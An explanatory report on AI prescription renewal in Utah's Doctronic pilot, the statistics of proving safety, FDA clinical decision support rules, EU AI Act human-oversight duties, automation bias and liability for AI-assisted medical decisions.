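The overly cautious referrals matter less for safety, though they waste doctors' time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. But a change that approves the 22 requests referred needlessly may also approve some of the 48 referred with good reason. The company would need new evidence after such a change, because the phase-one results would describe an earlier version of the system.

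### What 250 cases without a serious error would prove

If no serious errors occur in *n* cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the calculation used for the Kenyan trial. For 250 cases, that limit is 1.2%, or one serious error in every 83 renewals. Software with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of completing phase one without a serious error.

A rarer error is much more likely to be missed completely. If the software makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, the probability that 250 cases contain none is 0.999<sup>250</sup>, or 78%.

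| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of seeing no error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even 1,250 cases therefore can't establish that serious errors are rarer than one in 1,000. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 100 serious errors. The table also assumes that cases are independent, but multiple renewals for the same patient are not.

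Sampling in phase three would be a weak way to find the remaining errors. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals in a year and makes ten serious errors. A random 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. The company could make the same number of reviews more useful by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin D renewals.

Agreement rates are also a poor measure of safety for the patients who most need protection. Suppose 2% of people asking for a renewal have a new condition that makes their drug dangerous. Only about five of the first 250 patients would have one, and software that approved every request would be right 98% of the time. If the software being tested caught four of the five, nobody could tell whether it usually catches 80% of such patients or catches nearly all of them and happened to miss one.

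Scripted patients would provide a better test. Researchers could write 200 cases in which the patient has a good reason not to continue the drug, mix them with ordinary requests, and count how many of the 200 the software refers to a doctor. If it referred 190, its true referral rate for such cases would probably be between 91% and 97%. They could also have some of the scripted patients leave out a diagnosis that appears in their medical records, as real patients will. Such a test would put nobody at risk and could have taken place before launch.

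Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of urgent online consultations, not prescription renewals. Its researchers compared the software's diagnoses and treatment plans with doctors' in 500 consultations, and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Because the study tested treatment choices for new complaints, it didn't show whether the software notices when an old treatment has become unsafe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that nobody had independently reviewed the study. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine quoted in the article, says Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

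The state also reported after about three months that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page with updates on the pilot, says the company rated its disagreements with doctors as posing "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor was approving every renewal at the time, so it doesn't show what would happen to patients once that approval ends. The state also relied on reports from the company and the public, and a patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal may not connect the two.

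### The medical board's demand for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April 2026 demanding that it suspend the pilot immediately. News From The States reports that the members thought the state should have included them in the process. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they learned of the programme from news reports in January. He said he often finds that a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months, so a drug that was right before may no longer be right.

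The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the data.

The point about doctors' review is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when the software renews prescriptions without prior approval. The letter says Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but without a minimum agreement rate or a limit on serious errors, it is unclear what would count as failing.

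In response to the board's criticism, the office proposed in its May memo to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it wanted the software to ask about bleeding, recent decline in neurological function, new painkillers and planned operations, and to refer the patient to a doctor after any worrying answer. It also wanted the first renewal of these drugs limited to 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90, and current laboratory results on file. These precautions are sensible, but the experts who reviewed the list before launch had left flecainide on it, which is less reassuring.

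In the memo, the office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. It rejected a strict requirement, under which a patient would need either a retrievable record or a free online appointment with a doctor. It recommended that the software encourage patients to choose one of these, and ask those who declined both for a reason. It argued mainly that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But in the same memo it asked for laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, so a stricter rule for those drugs would have been more consistent.

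### The case for easier access

The best argument for the pilot is that people who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and research associating missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

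These figures don't show how many deaths the software could prevent. People also skip drugs because of side effects, forgetfulness or cost, and those who miss doses may be sicker in other ways. Utah already lets pharmacists provide an emergency refill of many drugs, usually for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The memo reasonably cites this as evidence that the state accepts renewals based on limited information, but it also means that some patients who run out have another way to avoid a gap in treatment.

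It is fairer to compare Doctronic with ordinary renewals than with a careful appointment. The memo says busy clinics often process renewals in a queue, where a doctor who may not know the patient approves them with little review. Software that asks every patient about side effects might be safer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to Doctronic or their usual clinic and comparing missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions. The state says on its status page that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

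Easier renewals could also harm patients in a way the agreement rate doesn't measure. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A woman who renews her blood pressure pills online may get the right pills but miss the visit at which her doctor would have found diabetes. The agreement limits how many times she can renew without seeing a clinician, so this risk depends largely on where Doctronic sets the limit.

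### Liability and the spread of AI prescribing

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides list changes to the terms among its improvements. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the software.

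Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law and a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group, says that courts have not yet worked out liability for AI, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. Insurance may provide money for an injured patient, but she would still have to prove that somebody was at fault. The waiver also leaves a gap in professional discipline, because the state can act against the licence of a doctor who carelessly renews a dangerous drug, but the software has no licence. The state can end the agreement at any time, though this is a blunt response to one bad renewal.

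Mello also worries about scope creep, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk, but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned. There are already signs of this. Pavelle hopes to add injected diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe, and in its slides the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. A good record with cholesterol pills would be weak evidence that any of these uses is safe.

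### The pilot in late 2026

Doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). In July, Doctronic had expected to move to automated renewals soon. The first 12 months of the agreement, which allows one extension of up to a year, ended on 24 October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and removed two drugs from its list, although the state's slides mention only one removal.

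The state has also started an independent review, after Stanford Law School's article criticised it for not planning one. The slides describe it as "third-party validation of reported data". Checking that Doctronic reported its figures correctly would be useful, but wouldn't reveal errors that its physicians couldn't see. The reviewers should also compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records, and find out what happened to those patients afterwards.

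Utah has approved other pilots with staged review. August AI will renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Nolla Health's software goes further than Doctronic's by prescribing acne creams and gels to patients who have no earlier prescription. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 weekly after they go out. After that, monthly checks cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

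Even if 100 cases contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but far too high for blood thinners. Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's pilot would be more credible with the same arrangement, because the company's own physicians currently judge whether its software is ready to work without them.

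## What US and EU rules require of the human check

Utah had to waive state rules for Doctronic because the software may eventually act without a doctor's approval. When software only advises a doctor, US federal law can exempt it from regulation as a medical device, largely because the doctor can check the advice. EU law treats most such software as high-risk AI and requires developers to design it so that people can oversee it.

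### The US exemption

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support. The FDA explains its interpretation of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

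1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace. It can use a single blood glucose result, but not a stream of readings from a continuous monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a radiologist's written report or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
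4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out software that reads mammograms. The third rules out software that advises patients directly.

The fourth criterion makes the human check a condition of the exemption. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also alert the doctor if any patient data are missing.

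One of the agency's examples fails this criterion. The software lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and provide a summary of its performance. But the doctor can't tell which of the patient's data it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate cases, or what most influenced its recommendations.

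### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the law.

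One such condition was that software had to offer more than one option, as Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law. The National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

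The 2022 guidance also discussed urgent decisions and automation bias under the third criterion. The FDA has since removed that discussion, but it still considers both factors under the fourth criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that the removal lets doctors use software in more ways without it counting as a device, which overstates the effect on urgent decisions. The FDA says a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Sepsis alarms and software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours are therefore still devices, while software that estimates longer-term risk may escape enforcement.

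The 29 January correction deleted a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is still not entirely consistent, because several examples mention urgency under "Criterion 3 or 4", but urgent software fails the fourth criterion either way.

The FDA also says automation bias gets worse when decisions are urgent. But it does not generally require developers to measure how often the bias leads to mistakes. It says only that some may need to do usability tests.

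### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the developer, must supply a system that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
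- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

These oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For software that recommends cancer treatment, a safe stop might mean doctors can return to their usual guidelines and case meetings without delaying treatment.

*EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

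*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act divides these responsibilities badly. Automation bias occurs where people use the software, and working conditions can make it worse, but only the provider has a specific duty to enable awareness of it. A provider can display a warning on every screen but can't stop a hospital from giving one oncologist 60 recommendations to check in an afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require only awareness. The Pakistani trial supports this doubt, because its physicians had taken a course on evaluating AI and still missed planted errors.

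### When the duties apply to medical devices

The AI Act's high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

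The later date therefore applies to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as the law does for most diagnostic and decision support software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves fall outside the rules.

Industry groups wanted device law alone to govern these products. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices, so manufacturers will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. The overlap may shrink. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit where device law gives equal protection. It can limit the duties in Article 14, but not the hospital's duties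 under Article 26. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making device law the main framework.

Many older systems may never have to comply. The Act applies to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that a company can keep selling new units of the same model if the design stays materially unchanged. This gives companies a reason to launch before August 2028 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the software safer.

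Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley presents this date as a general extension for such systems, but it appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so it is more likely a final deadline for older systems.

### A tool that recommends one chemotherapy regimen

Suppose a company sells software that reads a patient's diagnosis, cancer stage, pathology report, age and blood results and recommends a single chemotherapy regimen. For a 72-year-old woman with advanced bowel cancer, it recommends regimen P. Patients like her live a median of 14 months on P, with severe fatigue, and 11 months on regimen Q, with mild side effects.

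The tool probably meets the first two US criteria. It would fail the first if it analysed images of the tumour or a file of genetic variants itself. It could meet the fourth because oncologists usually have days to choose a regimen, but the company would have to show them the underlying studies and explain how the software reached its recommendation.

The third criterion is harder, because the FDA will overlook a single recommendation only if no other option is clinically appropriate. If survival is all that matters, P might be the only appropriate choice. If the woman would rather have 11 good months than 14 exhausting ones, Q is appropriate too. The FDA therefore has to decide whether her goals count before it can decide whether the tool qualifies. Most oncologists would probably consider both regimens reasonable, in which case the tool is a device that the FDA should regulate.

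The company could avoid this by listing P first and Q second. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a prioritised list of approved chemotherapy drugs, if the doctor can see the studies and the basis for the order. They also include software that identifies a patient as part of the group for which the FDA approved a particular chemotherapy drug. A small change in presentation could therefore exempt the tool, even if busy doctors almost always chose the first item. The list would still be better for this woman, because her oncologist would at least see Q.

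In the EU, the number of options would make no difference. The tool would almost certainly need an outside assessment as a medical device, so it would count as high-risk. From August 2028, the company would have to make the tool's limitations clear, for example if it had been tested on few patients over 70. The oncologist would have to be able to choose Q instead, and the hospital would have to make sure she had the training and authority to do so. But if the company began selling the tool in June 2028 and never significantly changed it, these duties might never apply.

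### Benefit, errors and the patient's goals

Neither the US exemption nor Article 14 requires proof that patients do better. A company whose software is exempt doesn't have to submit any evidence to the FDA. The agency recommends that companies describe their validation studies to doctors, but sets no minimum result. EU device law requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer supports its claims with clinical data, but the evaluation doesn't have to include a randomised trial that measures survival or quality of life.

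The rules also don't clearly require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", which suggests that somebody should check whether they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to do so. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that staff were trained and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch people oversee the system and count how many errors they detect and correct.

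A checklist is cheap, but a hospital could pass it even if its doctors missed every error. Testing the doctors is much more informative but expensive. Suppose a hospital puts 20 wrong AI recommendations into an oncologist's practice cases and she catches 14. Her true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so the hospital would need to combine results from many doctors. It would also need to count how often the doctors rejected correct advice, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error.

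Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to run one large test with planted errors before launch, and for hospitals to repeat a smaller version after major updates. This would cost far less than a full test at every hospital, but the developer's results might not apply to a hospital where doctors are much busier.

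Both texts say little about the patient's goals. The FDA's examples include software that uses patient preferences, among other things, to plan treatment for cognitive impairment, and software that estimates the risks of a lung transplant to support shared decision making. But these are illustrations, and the software in another example ranks chemotherapy drugs using only diagnosis, demographics and study results. The FDA expects that software to disclose the basis for its ranking, which would partly answer McDougall's complaint that Watson's values were hidden. An oncologist could see that survival determined the order, but the ranking still wouldn't reflect whether survival was the patient's main goal.

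Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes free and informed consent to medical treatment, a lawyer could plausibly argue that overseers should check whether the AI's advice ignores a patient's wishes. But Article 14 does not explicitly require developers to record those wishes or doctors to ask about them.

### When a signature counts as review

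A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum shows how little a formal review can involve. It reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

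Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple software that matched codes, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the denials could do, because refusing to pay for a test that has already taken place is less dangerous than refusing the test, although the patient may receive the bill. A doctor may also have little to add if a claim has the wrong code. But the reply doesn't show that the doctors exercised medical judgement. Their signatures added nothing if the software could safely reject these claims alone, and 1.2 seconds was not enough time if the claims needed a doctor's judgement.

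These decisions concerned payment rather than diagnosis or treatment, so the FDA's criteria would not cover them. But an oncologist could approve the invented tool's recommendations just as quickly. This would not by itself end the tool's US exemption, which depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, not on whether a particular doctor reads the studies. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have a stronger case that oversight was ineffective, especially if the hospital had given the oncologist too little time. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that she must catch.

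A minimum review time would be a poor test of whether doctors check the software's recommendations. An oncologist who has already studied a case may need only two seconds to see that the software agrees with her, while another could leave the page open for five minutes and read nothing. The share of recommendations that doctors change is more useful, but a low share could mean either careless review or excellent software. Planting errors to see whether doctors catch them would help distinguish the two.

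### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that people can end up taking the blame for automated systems they barely control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. The US exemption could encourage this shifting of blame, because a developer qualifies partly by enabling doctors to use their own judgement. If a patient is injured, the developer can then say that the doctor should have used that judgement.

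The main reply is that responsibility keeps doctors attentive. An oncologist who knows she will have to answer for a fatal dose has a strong reason to check it. Some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But the students could check the automated advice against other instruments, and accountability can't help a doctor who has no way to discover the mistake.

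Responsibility should therefore depend on what each party could have done. If the invented tool recommends a drug that damages the kidneys, and the chart on the same screen shows kidney failure, it is fair to hold the oncologist responsible for missing the kidney failure. If the software has copied a survival figure wrongly from a study, she might need hours to find the error, but the developer could have found it before launch. If the hospital scheduled only one minute per patient, it bears much of the responsibility.

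Public opinion may not follow this division. Bernstein and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The jurors answered individually after reading a short case, without the evidence and deliberation of a real trial. Still, their answers support Toro-Tobon and colleagues' concern that a doctor takes a legal risk by overruling an AI. The experiment did not cover cases in which a doctor harms a patient by following wrong AI advice.

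Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 determines who compensates an injured patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will make it easier for patients to claim against developers. They will not have to prove negligence, though they will generally have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. Hospitals could help courts judge these claims by recording what the software displayed, what information the doctor could see and how many other cases she had to review that day.
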